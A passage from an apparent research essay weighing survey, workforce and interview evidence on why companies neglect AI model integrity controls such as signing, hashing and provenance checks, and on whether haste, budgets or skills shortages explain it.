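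The fall from 97% to 92% is not good evidence of progress. The 97% represents about 76 companies and the 92% about 116, and Ponemon recruits a different set each year. IBM warns that the sampling wasn't scientific, so margins of error don't apply. It also believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, so typical companies may be worse off than these figures suggest.

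### How little the surveys ask about integrity

Access control is only one part of integrity. It can keep outsiders away from a model's weights, but it won't detect secret changes by an authorised employee or a backdoor that was already in the model when the company downloaded it. None of the surveys' headline figures covers model signing, model provenance or checks for tampering after release.

IBM reported in 2025 that 32% of organisations regularly audited their models and 30% had "robust training data validation". The question about validation made little sense for many of the organisations, because a company that rents a model has no training data to validate, and only 26% of the AI incidents involved a model that the company had trained itself. It is also unclear whether these percentages cover all 600 organisations or only those with an AI incident. The same report states that 63%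 of organisations had no AI governance policies in place and, a few pages later, that 87% had no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk.

The 2025 figures include few reports of actual tampering. Among organisations with an AI incident, 15% (about 12) reported data poisoning and 29% (about 23) reported a loss of data integrity. These figures exclude any cases that went unnoticed.

The study's closest measure to two-person approval is whether an organisation has a strict approval process for deploying AI. In 2025, 45% of organisations with an AI governance policy had one. IBM asked only these organisations, which made up 37% of the total, so about 17% of all organisations had strict approval. ComplexDiscovery reports that the 45% fell to 38% in 2026, and that four of the other five controls measured in both years also declined. Only adversarial testing, in which a company attacks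 its own system to find weaknesses, became more common.

IBM's cost figures could also mislead a company deciding what integrity is worth. In 2026, incidents involving malicious models cost an average of $4.94 million, almost the same as the average breach. But IBM counts the breached organisation's spending on investigation, notification, recovery and fines, plus its lost business. Losses to customers and other outsiders, which may be most of the damage from a tampered model, are included only if they reached the company as refunds, fines or lost sales.

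Surveys by consultancies have the same gap. For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), PwC questioned 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. Among security and risk leaders, 52% named data poisoning as one of the AI-enabled attacks they were least prepared for. On average, companies had put in place only three of the seven data protection measures on PwC's list. PwC gives figures for two of them, classifying data by sensitivity (49%) and stopping sensitive data from leaving (48%). Both mainly protect secrets, and neither would stop poisoned data from coming in. BCG (2026), which surveyed 302 security chiefs with the research firm GLG, asked about newer measures such as detection of malicious instructions hidden in a model's input and limits on what AI agents can do, which would at least contain the harm from a tampered model.

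### Controls that arrive after the AI

Haste is only part of the timing problem, because controls may also be slow to introduce. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, surveyed 8,000 security professionals in 30 markets. Help Net Security's *Most organizations need six months or longer to roll out new security* reports that only 21% said their organisation could switch on a new security control within six months, even after the budget and approval were in place. The share was 52% in the 8% of organisations that Cisco rated highest, which implies about 18% in the rest.

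Help Net Security notes that the comparison with the top group is close to circular. Internal friction makes up half of the score, so the top group will have less of it almost by definition. The 21% doesn't depend on the score, but it is an estimate by security staff, who blamed procurement, the IT department and senior executives for the delays. The question was also about security controls in general, and signing a model may be quicker than the average project.

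If the figure is roughly right, a company can end up with unprotected AI without skipping any steps. Suppose it approves an AI product and the controls for it on the same day. The product takes three months to build and the controls take seven, so the product will run without them for four months unless the company delays the launch.

Delaying a launch until the controls are ready may not be the right decision, even for society. In the economic models' worked example, each week of delay cost $1.5 million and the expected loss to society was $20 million. A six-month delay would cost $39 million, nearly twice what it could save. It would make more sense to launch the product with very limited access to other systems and widen that access as the controls arrived. A survey would still count this company as having deployed AI before securing it.

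More companies seem to be checking that AI tools are secure before using them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who said their organisation had a set process for this rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Of the 2026 respondents, 40% said their organisation reviewed its tools periodically and 24% said it did so only once. If competition were steadily pushing security aside, the share with a set process should have fallen.

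The question sets a low bar, however, because a form that the supplier fills in would count as a process just as a thorough technical test would. The 804 respondents also included academics and people from civil society and the public sector, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026), so the survey doesn't cover only companies.

Surveys disagree about whether AI policies are becoming more common. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, reports in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that the share of respondents whose organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year. In IBM's study, the share of organisations with a governance policy fell from 37% to 32%. Both could be right. IBM studies only organisations that have had breaches, so if those with good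 policies got better at avoiding breaches, they would drop out of its sample and leave the rest looking worse. The fall could equally be chance, since IBM's sample changes every year.

ISACA also asked security professionals whether their organisations had ever rehearsed an AI incident. Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, reports that 64% of more than 1,800 respondents worldwide said theirs never had, 17% said theirs included AI in broader exercises, and only 8% said theirs rehearsed AI incidents regularly. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) presented a figure of 71% as if it applied to organisations in general, but it comes from ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026), which covers Europe. In India, the share that had never rehearsed one was 49%, according to The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response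 plans* (2026), though only 147 people there responded.

Even the companies that do rehearse may not be practising for tampering. ISACA's example scenarios are sensitive data leaks, AI-assisted phishing and misuse by employees. A secretly altered model would need a different response, starting with stopping it and restoring the last approved version. In ISACA's larger poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Many of them work in audit or privacy and may have had no reason to know, so someone else at their company might know.

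Pressure to reach the market is a poor explanation for the missing incident exercises, because an exercise can take an afternoon and needn't delay a launch. Companies that skip them may think an AI incident is unlikely, or may not have given anyone the job of organising an exercise.

### Who answers for AI risk

PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who is accountable for AI risk. The most common answer was the technology function (29%), followed by a dedicated AI leader or team (26%) and the security function (17%). These answers show that companies differ from one another, but not that companies are confused internally. A bank where the head of AI is accountable and a retailer where the chief technology officer is accountable may both have clear arrangements.

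A survey that questioned only security chiefs gives some evidence of real confusion about who is responsible for AI. Nearly all of the 650 chief information security officers surveyed for Cisco's *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs' Path to Digital Resilience* (2026) said they were now responsible for AI governance and risk management, which is hard to reconcile with PwC's 17%. Security chiefs may do the work while another executive is formally accountable for it. Alternatively, several executives in the same company may each believe that AI risk belongs to them, or that it belongs to somebody else. Only a survey that questioned several people at each company could distinguish between these explanations.

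The difference matters for integrity controls because they often involve more than one department. The team that trains or downloads a model has to sign it or record its hash, and the team that runs it has to check the signature or hash. A security chief may be responsible for preventing tampering but unable to make either team do this.

In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 79% of security chiefs said their employers expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026). This doesn't show whether they could have hired the people they wanted. But most of those surveyed also believed that their existing controls addressed the risks of AI. If they are right, the lack of extra resources isn't much of a problem.

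Security chiefs who are satisfied with their AI controls may be right about the risk they have in mind. Proofpoint's survey focuses on employees putting customer data into public AI tools, and existing leak-prevention software can catch some of that. The same software would not detect a change to a model's weights, so a security chief could be satisfied even if the company has no integrity controls.

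### Bigger budgets and paused projects

The surveys also contain considerable evidence that companies do not neglect security. In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected their security budgets to grow, up six percentage points from a year earlier. The *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) by ISG, a technology research and advisory firm, found an average increase of 5%.

According to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), only 49% of breached organisations planned to invest more in security afterwards, down from 63% the year before. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the figure at 64%, and at 85% among organisations that had become aware of what the newest AI models could do in a cyberattack. The 85% comes from a follow-up in May 2026. Of the original 602 organisations, 456 replied, and 356 of those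 were aware of the new models. Some of the gap between 64% and 85% could reflect which companies replied. Even so, it fits the idea that companies had misjudged the odds of an attack and revised them on learning more.

Companies can raise their security budgets and still underinvest. The best amount to spend rises with the potential loss, so a company that doubles its use of AI and adds 5% to its security budget may fall further behind. ISG found that 58% of respondents considered their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks, despite the increases. A larger total also doesn't show how much goes to integrity. PwC's respondents planned to spend more, while the share with all seven data protection measures fully in place fell from 7% to 5%.

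The finding that least fits the haste explanation comes from Cognizant (2026), an IT services company that polled 201 senior security leaders in the United States. Within the past year, 82% had paused an AI deployment specifically because of security concerns. Budgets had risen at 97% of their organisations, and by more than 15% at 43% of them.

How much this counts against haste depends on details missing from the figure. A company that delayed one chatbot for a week and launched 40 other products unchecked would count the same as one that stopped every project until it passed a review. A pause can even result from haste, if security staff first heard about the project when it was nearly finished. But the figure does show that, at least in this group, speed does not always take priority.

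Cognizant's other numbers are a reason for caution about the whole poll. It reports that 83% of organisations had an AI-related security incident in the past 24 months. That is four times the rate in IBM's study, even though IBM studied only organisations with breaches, so Cognizant must be counting much smaller events. It also reports that 93% had experienced prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, although only 83% had experienced any AI incident. Perhaps the 93% has a different base, or perhaps failed attempts counted in one question and not in the other.

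Cognizant also explains differences in incident rates in two ways. Companies whose security is led by a chief information security officer had the highest rate, 93%, which Cognizant suggests is because they detect incidents better. Companies with complete visibility into their AI systems had a below-average rate, 71%, and Cognizant credits the visibility with reducing incidents. Both effects may exist, but the poll doesn't show how much each contributes. For tampering, the detection effect is probably stronger, because a company that never compares its model weights with an approved copy will have no tampering to report.

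### Sponsors, respondents and hindsight

Most of the sponsors sell something the findings recommend. IBM sells identity and access management, and ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM's study favours products of that kind. PwC concludes that outside managed services have become essential. ISACA offers AI courses and certificates. Cognizant, which modernises companies' computer systems, concludes that companies should treat security and modernisation as a single list of work.

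This affects which questions get asked and which results reach the press release, but it doesn't make the numbers false, and IBM in particular is frank about the limits of its sampling. IBM can readily sell a product to a company with an access control failure. It has much less to sell to a company that doesn't know where its training data came from, which may be part of why provenance hardly appears.

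Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more open about the same problem in *AI Security Priorities*. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security, and the paper names the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the methods or conclusions favoured the company. Drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts, Gekker and colleagues also say that the gap between AI adoption and security readiness is widening. Their claim is a little easier to trust than a vendor's, though it still comes from people who work on AI security.

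Respondents have reasons to slant their answers. Security staff may want bigger budgets, and a widely read survey that calls them underfunded can help. After a breach, "we moved too fast" is an easy explanation because it sounds ambitious and spreads the blame across the whole company. Few executives would tell an interviewer that they rejected a control because most of the damage would fall on customers, even though the economic models suggest that this happens.

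### Whether surveys can identify haste as the cause

IBM claimed in a 2025 press release that organisations are "bypassing security and governance for AI in favor of do-it-now AI adoption". Its evidence is a count of missing controls and policies, which doesn't show whether haste was the reason. A company might also lack a control because it thinks an attack is unlikely, has nobody in charge, or is still waiting for a control it has ordered.

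People often draw a similar unsupported conclusion from forecasts. Cisco's *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026) contrasts the 83% of organisations that plan to deploy AI agents, which can take actions on their own, with the 29% that feel prepared to secure them. This 54-point gap would show haste only if those companies deployed agents while still unprepared, because a company that plans to deploy them next year doesn't need to be ready today.

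The surveys do support the more modest claim that many organisations run AI without basic protections and that their own staff regard this as a problem. To link the missing protections to speed, a survey would have to ask when the AI went live, when each control started working, and whether anyone proposed waiting. It could then compare companies under different amounts of competitive pressure. If a race to market is the main cause, a company with close rivals should skip more controls than a public agency using the same AI.

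Existing samples are too small to compare AI incidents at public bodies with those at other organisations. Public bodies made up 7% of IBM's 2025 sample, or about 42 organisations. At the average rate, only five or six of them would have had an AI incident.

These surveys are also of little use for studying frontier developers, among whom competition is probably most intense. There are so few of these developers that their answers would be lost among those of banks, factories and shops in an anonymous sample of 8,000 security professionals. Even an accurate finding that most companies hurried, or that most didn't, might not hold for the few whose models the others use.

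## Is there a shortage of skilled people?

A company may want integrity controls but have nobody who can build them. The essay on Schneier on Security lists a lack of specialist knowledge among the reasons companies underinvest. That could mean a skills gap, where existing staff lack an ability their work needs, or a skills shortage, where employers can't find enough qualified people to hire at the pay they offer. The definition of a shortage includes pay because a company that offers too little will find few applicants even when there are plenty of qualified people.

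### What integrity work requires

Integrity work draws on four fields. Security engineers protect signing keys, limit who can reach the weights and keep logs that nobody can rewrite. Machine-learning specialists can judge whether an odd jump in a training record is noise or a sign of tampering. Data engineers track where billions of documents came from and what each filter removed. Defence against insiders involves designing approval rules, spotting unusual behaviour by authorised staff and investigating colleagues lawfully, which is partly a job for lawyers and personnel managers.

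Few people know both security and machine learning, because people learn them in separate careers. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey by ISC2, an association that certifies security staff, found that 56% of respondents had come into security from IT and 10% through a cybersecurity education. People in IT jobs learn about networks, servers and user accounts, but rarely about training models. Machine-learning researchers tend to know how to train models but not how to secure systems.

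Employers have also given people little reason to learn the combination. The closest match among advertised jobs is probably the AI forensics expert, who searches training data, weights and logs for poisoning or tampering after an AI system fails. Cisco's *Spotlight report* presents research by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies that includes Google, IBM and Microsoft. The report estimates that employers across the G7 countries post only 150 to 200 adverts every six months for forensics staff with AI skills.

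No single person needs all four skills, though, and many established controls need only one. An ordinary administrator can sign a model or set up two-person approval. The rare combination of skills matters most for unsolved problems, such as finding hidden backdoors. A lack of specialists could help explain why that research is slow, but it doesn't explain well why a company leaves its models unsigned.

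### What security staff report

ISC2 surveyed 16,029 security professionals and managers online in mid-2025. Of these, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who said they had the right number of people rose from 30% to 34%. The 59% figure is therefore better evidence of a skills gap than of a shortage of people to hire.

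Respondents most often said their teams needed AI skills (41%), followed by cloud security (36%). Much of this demand seems to be for using AI, not protecting it. When ISC2 asked which AI skills security staff should have, 42% chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, 35% chose defending models from attack and 30% chose data integrity and privacy. Defence against insiders was not among the six needs that respondents named most often.

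Asked about the causes, 30% of respondents said their organisation couldn't find people with the right skills, 29% said it lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said it could find the right people but couldn't afford them. Respondents could give several answers, so the last two figures can't be added together, but they cited a lack of money about as often as a lack of skilled candidates. In the 2024 edition, lack of budget was the top reason for staff shortages, at 39%, according to ASIS International, an association of security managers.

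A further 21% said their IT department had adopted new technology before the organisation could get the skills to secure it. They described a skills gap caused by haste, which would have been smaller if their companies had waited or trained people during the project.

*SANS Research* (2026) describes a smaller survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and GIAC, its certification body. The survey drew almost 1,000 responses from practitioners, leaders and personnel staff in six regions. Asked to choose the bigger problem, 60% of respondents picked "not having the right staff" and 40% picked "not enough staff". The first answer had led by only four points the year before.

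Many teams presumably have both problems, and neither answer explains the cause. A more useful question was what mainly stopped organisations from closing their skills gaps, to which 36% answered budget and 21% answered time. Lack of time is partly a budget problem too, since a larger team could spare people for training.

SANS sells courses and ISC2 sells certificates, so both, like ISACA, benefit if employers conclude that their staff need more skills. But in 2025 ISC2 dropped its best-known number, an estimate of how many more security workers the world needed. It had based the estimate on how many people respondents said their organisations required. An economist wouldn't count that as demand, because it doesn't show how many people those organisations would have paid for.

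### A smaller gap in Britain

The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, produced by the research firms Ipsos and Perspective Economics, instead combines representative telephone surveys with counts of job adverts, graduates and apprentices. It estimates how many more security workers the country needs each year than enter the workforce. This shortfall was 11,100 in the 2023 report, 3,500 in the 2024 report and 3,800 in the 2025 report. The latest figure is less than 3% of a workforce of about 143,000.

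Supply and demand both contributed to the fall. The number of cybersecurity graduates rose by about 20% in the latest year with figures. Adverts for core security jobs, where security is the main part of the work, fell by 33% in 2024, the second yearly fall in a row. The government updated the report in February 2026, but its surveys and job adverts date from 2024, so it can't show how the spread of AI has affected hiring since then.

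The same report found that 49% of businesses lacked basic skills, such as setting up a firewall or detecting malicious software. This figure and the small shortfall can both be right because they measure different things. The survey covers businesses with as few as one employee, and most firms that small will never hire a security specialist. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2023* put the share at 50%, about the same as in the two years before, even though job adverts had just risen by 30%. Because the share stayed at about half through both a hiring boom and a slump, it is a poor guide to how hard it is to hire.

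### How to tell a shortage from a budget decision

An employer that badly wants a scarce worker will usually offer more money, keep looking, and train somebody if the search fails. An employer that has decided to spend less will stop looking. The two cases should leave different traces:

| Sign | If qualified people are scarce | If employers limit their spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rises quickly | Rises slowly or not at all |
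| Job adverts | Stay high | Fall |
| Time to fill a post | Long, especially for the scarcest skills | Long mainly where approvals or freezes cause delay |
| Layoffs | Rare | Common |
| Junior posts and training | Grow | Shrink |

The test works best when several signs point the same way, because no single sign is conclusive. Job adverts can fall because software has taken over some of the work, or because employers have given up on finding anyone. Pay can lag for a year or two if a company has rigid salary bands.

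### General security staff

For most security jobs, budgets seem to limit hiring more than a shortage of skilled people does. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that the staffing firm CyberSN counted 235,786 adverts in the United States between January and September 2026, down from 320,210 in the same months of 2025. However, *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) points out that 2025 was an unusually strong year. The 2026 count is about 4% below that of 2024 and 14% below that of 2023, so the market has shrunk less than the one-year fall suggests.

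The AI Workforce Consortium, by contrast, found that security adverts across the G7 rose by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026, compared with a year earlier. Its figures came from the job site Indeed, a member of the consortium. The two counts overlap only from January to March, use different job sites and cover different countries. Even so, they are hard to reconcile, because the United States is by far the largest G7 economy. CyberSN removed duplicate adverts, which would matter if employers now post the same job in more places. Hiring may also have grown elsewhere while it fell in the United States.

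In ISC2's survey, 24% of respondents said their organisation had laid off security staff in the past year, and 39% reported a hiring freeze. Layoffs were most common at cloud companies (33%), followed by hardware and software companies (31%). These are the industries closest to AI development. The people laid off may not have known how to protect a training run, but many could probably have managed signing keys or access logs.

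Pay rises show no sign that employers are bidding against each other for staff. In the year before the survey, 20% of ISC2's respondents had no rise, 57% had a rise of 1% to 9%, and 20% had a rise of more than 10%. ISC2 doesn't compare these figures with those for other occupations, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on layoffs. But Shepherd (2026), in *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack*, reports that poor pay was among the common reasons European security staff gave for leaving. Employers that lose staff over pay and don't raise it are partly causing their own shortage.

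Employers are also doing less to develop new people. The share of British adverts open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024. Across the G7, the consortium found that adverts with "senior" in the title grew by 65% while those for juniors grew by 5.9%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*. ISACA found in 2025 that 29% of enterprises trained staff from other departments to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier, even though almost half of its respondents said that most of their current security staff had come from outside the field.

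The strongest evidence for a true shortage concerns experienced people. At 55% of the organisations in the SANS survey, senior hires took six months or longer. In the same survey, 27% of respondents said staff with more than 15 years' experience were the hardest to find, and only 4% named entry-level staff.

Some of that scarcity results from companies' earlier decisions to train too few juniors. A company that trains a beginner pays the whole cost and may lose the person to a rival, so each company would rather hire people others have trained. In Britain, 52% of security firms' recruits came from the existing pool of security workers, and only 15% were starting their careers. Training too few people creates an externality like the ones in the economic models, except that it harms other employers instead of the company's customers.

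ISACA's figures on understaffing are harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* reports that 55% of ISACA's respondents in 2025 considered their team understaffed, down from 61% in 2024, and that 65% of organisations had unfilled posts. But 38% said that entry-level posts took three to six months to fill, and 39% said the same of more senior posts. If a shortage of skilled people caused the delay, senior posts should take noticeably longer to fill. The similar figures suggest that much of the wait comes from the hiring process itself, though the SANS survey found a much larger difference between junior and senior posts.

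A post may also be unfilled because the company has paused hiring for it. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, told Zorz that when a senior executive leaves, companies often put open security jobs on hold until the successor has set priorities. A survey would count such a job as unfilled even if qualified people had applied.

The share of ISACA's respondents who called their team understaffed has also moved almost in step with the share who called it underfunded. In 2024, 61% said understaffed and 59% said underfunded, and in 2025 the shares were 55% and 53%. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives shares of 56% and 55% for European respondents in 2026. The same people may simply complain about both. Still, the close match makes reported understaffing weaker evidence that skilled workers are scarce.

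Employers do find money for some security jobs. In CyberSN's data, governance, risk and compliance jobs, which involve answering to auditors and regulators, grew from 9.4% of US adverts in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026. Defence jobs, which include the engineers who run security controls, fell from 47.1% to 41.5%. In the SANS survey, 95% of organisations said that regulations affected their hiring, compared with 40% a year earlier. That jump is too large to take at face value, and a change in the question might explain part of it. But both sources suggest that companies tend to hire for work that outsiders check, and few outsiders check whether a company has signed its models.

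### AI security specialists

A real shortage looks more likely in jobs that involve protecting AI itself. CyberSN's count of adverts for AI security engineers rose by 268% in a year, while adverts for most other security jobs fell. Cisco's *Spotlight report* found that US adverts that list AI skills offered a median salary 14.9% above the median for all security adverts. In an ISACA poll about 2026, 62% of respondents expected their organisation to hire for audit, risk or security roles, and 44% of those expected trouble finding qualified people.

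Each of these figures has a limit. The 268% rise brought the total to only about 2,400 adverts, from an implied 650 or so the year before. The new total is roughly 1% of all US security adverts. ISACA's question covered auditors and risk managers as well as AI specialists, and only about 27% of everyone polled both planned to hire and expected difficulty.

The salary premium covers any security job that lists AI skills, including jobs where the employee only needs to use AI tools. Senior jobs may list these skills more often, so some of the premium may be for experience. The premium was also measured only once, and a shortage should make it grow from year to year.

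Estimates of how many adverts mention AI also differ. The consortium found that 28.5% of G7 security adverts required AI skills in the six months to March 2026, double the 14.2% of a year earlier. CyberSN found that the share of US adverts mentioning AI or machine learning was about level, at 14.6% in 2026 and 15.1% in 2025. The consortium used its own list of keywords, and a broader list might explain its higher figure, but it is less clear why that figure doubled while CyberSN's barely changed. The rise in jobs devoted to AI security is better evidence of demand, because an employer can easily add "AI" to an old job description.

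The SANS survey suggests that hiring AI security specialists is possible, at least for employers willing to create the job. Among organisations that had added new security roles, 34% had filled posts for specialists in AI and machine-learning security, and 32% had added AI security engineers. These percentages don't show how many organisations tried to hire and failed, or whether the people hired were competent.

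Most companies have probably never advertised such a job. Employers placed about 2,400 adverts in nine months across the United States, so a lack of suitable applicants can have directly frustrated only a small number of them. A shortage might still deter a company from advertising, if it assumes that nobody it could afford would apply. But the company might equally have decided that the work isn't worth a salary, and its staff could describe either case as a lack of expertise.

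The worked example from the economic models gives a rough estimate of how a rise in pay should affect security. The company's best security budget was $1.24 million. If it spent the whole budget on staff and they became 14.9% more expensive, each dollar would buy about 13% less protection. The best budget would rise slightly to $1.25 million, and the attacker's chance of success would rise from 22% to 24%. If specialists cost three times as much as before, the best budget would fall to about $870,000 and the attacker would succeed 39% of the time. If they cost five times as much, the company should spend nothing.

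A pay premium of about 15% therefore can't explain why a company has no integrity controls at all, though a very large premium could. Advertised salaries don't show how large the premium is for the rarest specialists, those who could look for a disguised backdoor in a frontier model. These workforce surveys don't report on frontier developers separately, and those developers can offer pay that a hospital or a retailer could not match. The number of such specialists may therefore limit frontier developers more than their budgets do. This scarcity hardly matters to a company that only needs to check the signature on a downloaded model.

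### Whether AI tools reduce the need for staff

Many security teams now use AI for some of their own work. In ISC2's survey, 28% of respondents had built AI tools into their operations, and 63% of those using them reported a significant productivity gain. A quarter said their organisation was turning to AI and automation to make up for missing skills. Cisco asked 8,000 security professionals for up to three areas of investment over the next two years. AI-powered defence was the most common answer, chosen by 36%, while investment in people tied for fourth, chosen by 25%.

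So far this has reduced manual work more often than headcount. In the SANS survey, 49% of organisations reported less manual analysis and 16% reported a smaller headcount. Where roles had changed, the cuts fell most often on the analysts who monitor alerts (32%), followed by threat intelligence analysts (26%) and incident responders (22%). The savings are therefore largest in work that has little to do with integrity controls. A team could use the freed hours to set up signing or review its logs, but a manager could also use the savings to cut the budget.

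Both surveys probably understate what the tools can do now, since ISC2 collected its answers in mid-2025 and SANS published in March 2026. Cisco's *Spotlight report* cites Anthropic's description of its Claude Mythos Preview model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws. A model with those abilities can also write code that hashes a set of weights every hour and raises an alarm when they change. This weakens the argument that a company has nobody who could build established controls.

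Better tools also create work, because when AI finds thousands of flaws, somebody has to decide which ones to fix. The consortium expects this sorting to replace discovery as the bottleneck. In its panel discussion, Ian Molloy of IBM warned that people without expertise may keep approving whatever an AI agent recommends. That would undermine two-person approval in particular, which only works if the second person can judge the change.

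Automation may also make experienced staff scarcer in the long run. Analysts used to learn judgement by sorting routine alerts, which is the first job AI is taking over. Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) reports that experienced staff remain the hardest to recruit despite the new tools. If companies respond by hiring even fewer beginners, they will have fewer senior people to recruit in ten years, unless AI can do the senior work by then.

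A company that uses an AI agent to guard its models faces a difficulty specific to integrity, because it has to trust the agent, and anyone who tampers with the agent can get past it. The company could reduce this risk by basing the agent on a different developer's model, letting it raise alarms but not approve changes, and keeping its logs where it can't edit them. An ordinary security engineer can set up all of this, so a shortage of specialists is a weaker excuse for not doing it.

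## What people inside companies say in interviews and testimony

If an ordinary engineer can sign a model or hash its weights, why do companies' current engineers often skip it? Researchers have put versions of this question to well over a hundred people who build, buy or guard software and AI. Interviews show how people make these decisions, including who turned a control down and who assumed somebody else was handling it, but not how common any of this is. Researchers often find interviewees through their own contacts, and someone who doesn't mention an obstacle may have faced it but had a worse one in mind. A finding about ten of 15 interviewees therefore doesn't show that the same is true of 67% of companies.

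### Signing without checking

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 experienced practitioners at 13 organisations. The study covered ordinary software, but signing works in much the same way for an AI model. All 18 said their organisations signed their finished products, but only three checked signatures on components from outside. Fourteen worked in teams that required staff to sign code changes, but only three, from two organisations, said anyone verified those signatures. One engineer said of the team's code changes, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

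These companies put signing their own products ahead of checking incoming code, the reverse of what the economic models would suggest. A signature on a finished product mainly protects customers, while checking incoming code also protects the company, so a company that counted only its own losses should put checking first. The likely explanation is that outsiders ask for signatures and can see them, but cannot tell whether a company checks incoming code. One interviewee said that software platforms block unsigned programs, and four treated signing largely as a way to meet a requirement.

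The interviewees named these obstacles to signing, and each could name several:

| Obstacle | Interviewees (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Managing the signing keys | 10 |
| Fitting signing into existing systems | 6 |
| Nobody verifies the signatures | 6 |
| Lack of expertise | 5 |
| Tools that are hard to use | 4 |
| Different teams sign in different ways | 4 |
| Money, time and effort to set it up | 3 |
| Developers' attitudes | 3 |
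| No incentive from management | 2 |
| No demand from customers | 1 |

People inside companies mention skills shortages and older systems, but their most common complaint is the technical nuisance of guarding long-lived signing keys. Newer tools reduce this problem, and several interviewees pointed to Sigstore, which removes the need for staff to guard such a key.

People at ordinary companies would probably mention management incentives more often than these interviewees did. Most of the interviewees worked in security teams or for firms that sell security products, and six belonged to the organising committee of KubeCon, a conference on cloud software. The two who said that management gave signing little credit both worked for organisations whose main products were unrelated to security.

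The interviewees described 18 past failures, from flaws that nobody had exploited to deliberate attacks. Their companies fixed the immediate fault every time, but changed their wider security process after only six of the failures and changed how they signed software after only one.

Some early neglect of model signing was more excusable because basic questions about it were still open. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that practitioners at an industry meeting in September 2024 were still asking which of a model's files they should hash, and how to tell whether a model labelled Llama on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, really was Meta's. The OpenSSF format has since settled which files to hash, but confirming who published a model still depends on publishers signing and users checking.

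### Whose job it is

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) drew on interviews at 28 organisations. All of them considered the security of their AI important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Some expected their cloud provider to take care of it.

To find out why companies underinvest in these controls, Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023). The participants were recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, and most built predictive models for tasks such as forecasting sales or classifying images. Only one reported that the company had a team responsible for defending models against attacks. Others said the job fell to security staff, web developers or the owner of the firm, and one said, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security."

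Poisoned data enters when a company collects data, and the best chance to catch it comes during cleaning or training. The backdoor it creates does its damage once the product is in use. In the companies that Mink and colleagues heard about, different teams handled these stages and knew little of each other's work. Data scientists didn't know how colleagues had gathered the data, and one said that the team received it from the client and trained on it. Several assumed that internal data was safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

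More recent interviews suggest that people know more about the risks, but that it is still unclear who is responsible for them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who were building AI agents. Fifteen described risks that lay in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their role. One team depended on a tool with a vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool didn't consider the vulnerability a priority.

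Every developer in this group had tried to reduce at least one risk, whereas most of Mink's interviewees had done nothing about attacks on models. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had worked on reducing risks, so the difference isn't evidence of progress. They also studied only one company, and three of the researchers who analysed the transcripts worked there.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, found a similar pattern outside product teams. Ten of the 15 interviewees, all professionals in Ireland and the UK, wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Departments saw compliance as paperwork that distracted them from their real work, and wanted another department to do it. At least three interviewees knew of committees that companies had set up to fix this.

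Unclear ownership creates something like an externality inside a company. Suppose that recording and checking the hash of each approved model costs the training team $50,000 a year in staff time and saves the company $200,000 in expected losses, all of which would otherwise fall on the team that runs the service. The company should want the check, but the training team has no reason to pay for it from its own budget, so the company spends less than its own interests justify. A chief executive can fix this by giving one person the responsibility and the budget, whereas fixing losses to outsiders may take a new law.

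Nearly all the security chiefs Cisco surveyed said AI risk was now their responsibility, and the developers in the interviews often expected the security team to deal with attacks. But a data science manager at a bank told Mink and colleagues that the data science and security teams had never worked on a project together.

### What staff get credit for

Lee and colleagues asked each developer to rank five risks relevant to the product. Developers ranked a risk higher if it could lower the quality of the agent's work (14 people), discourage users from adopting the agent (13), cause failures in live use (12), threaten legal compliance (11) or hurt current business goals (9). A well-made backdoor does none of these until somebody triggers it, so a developer who ranked risks this way would probably put tampering near the bottom.

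The developers also tended to give lower priority to problems that looked easy to fix than to ones nobody yet knew how to solve. That makes sense for a research agenda, but it could lead teams to keep postponing established integrity controls, such as hash checks, because they are easy and dull.

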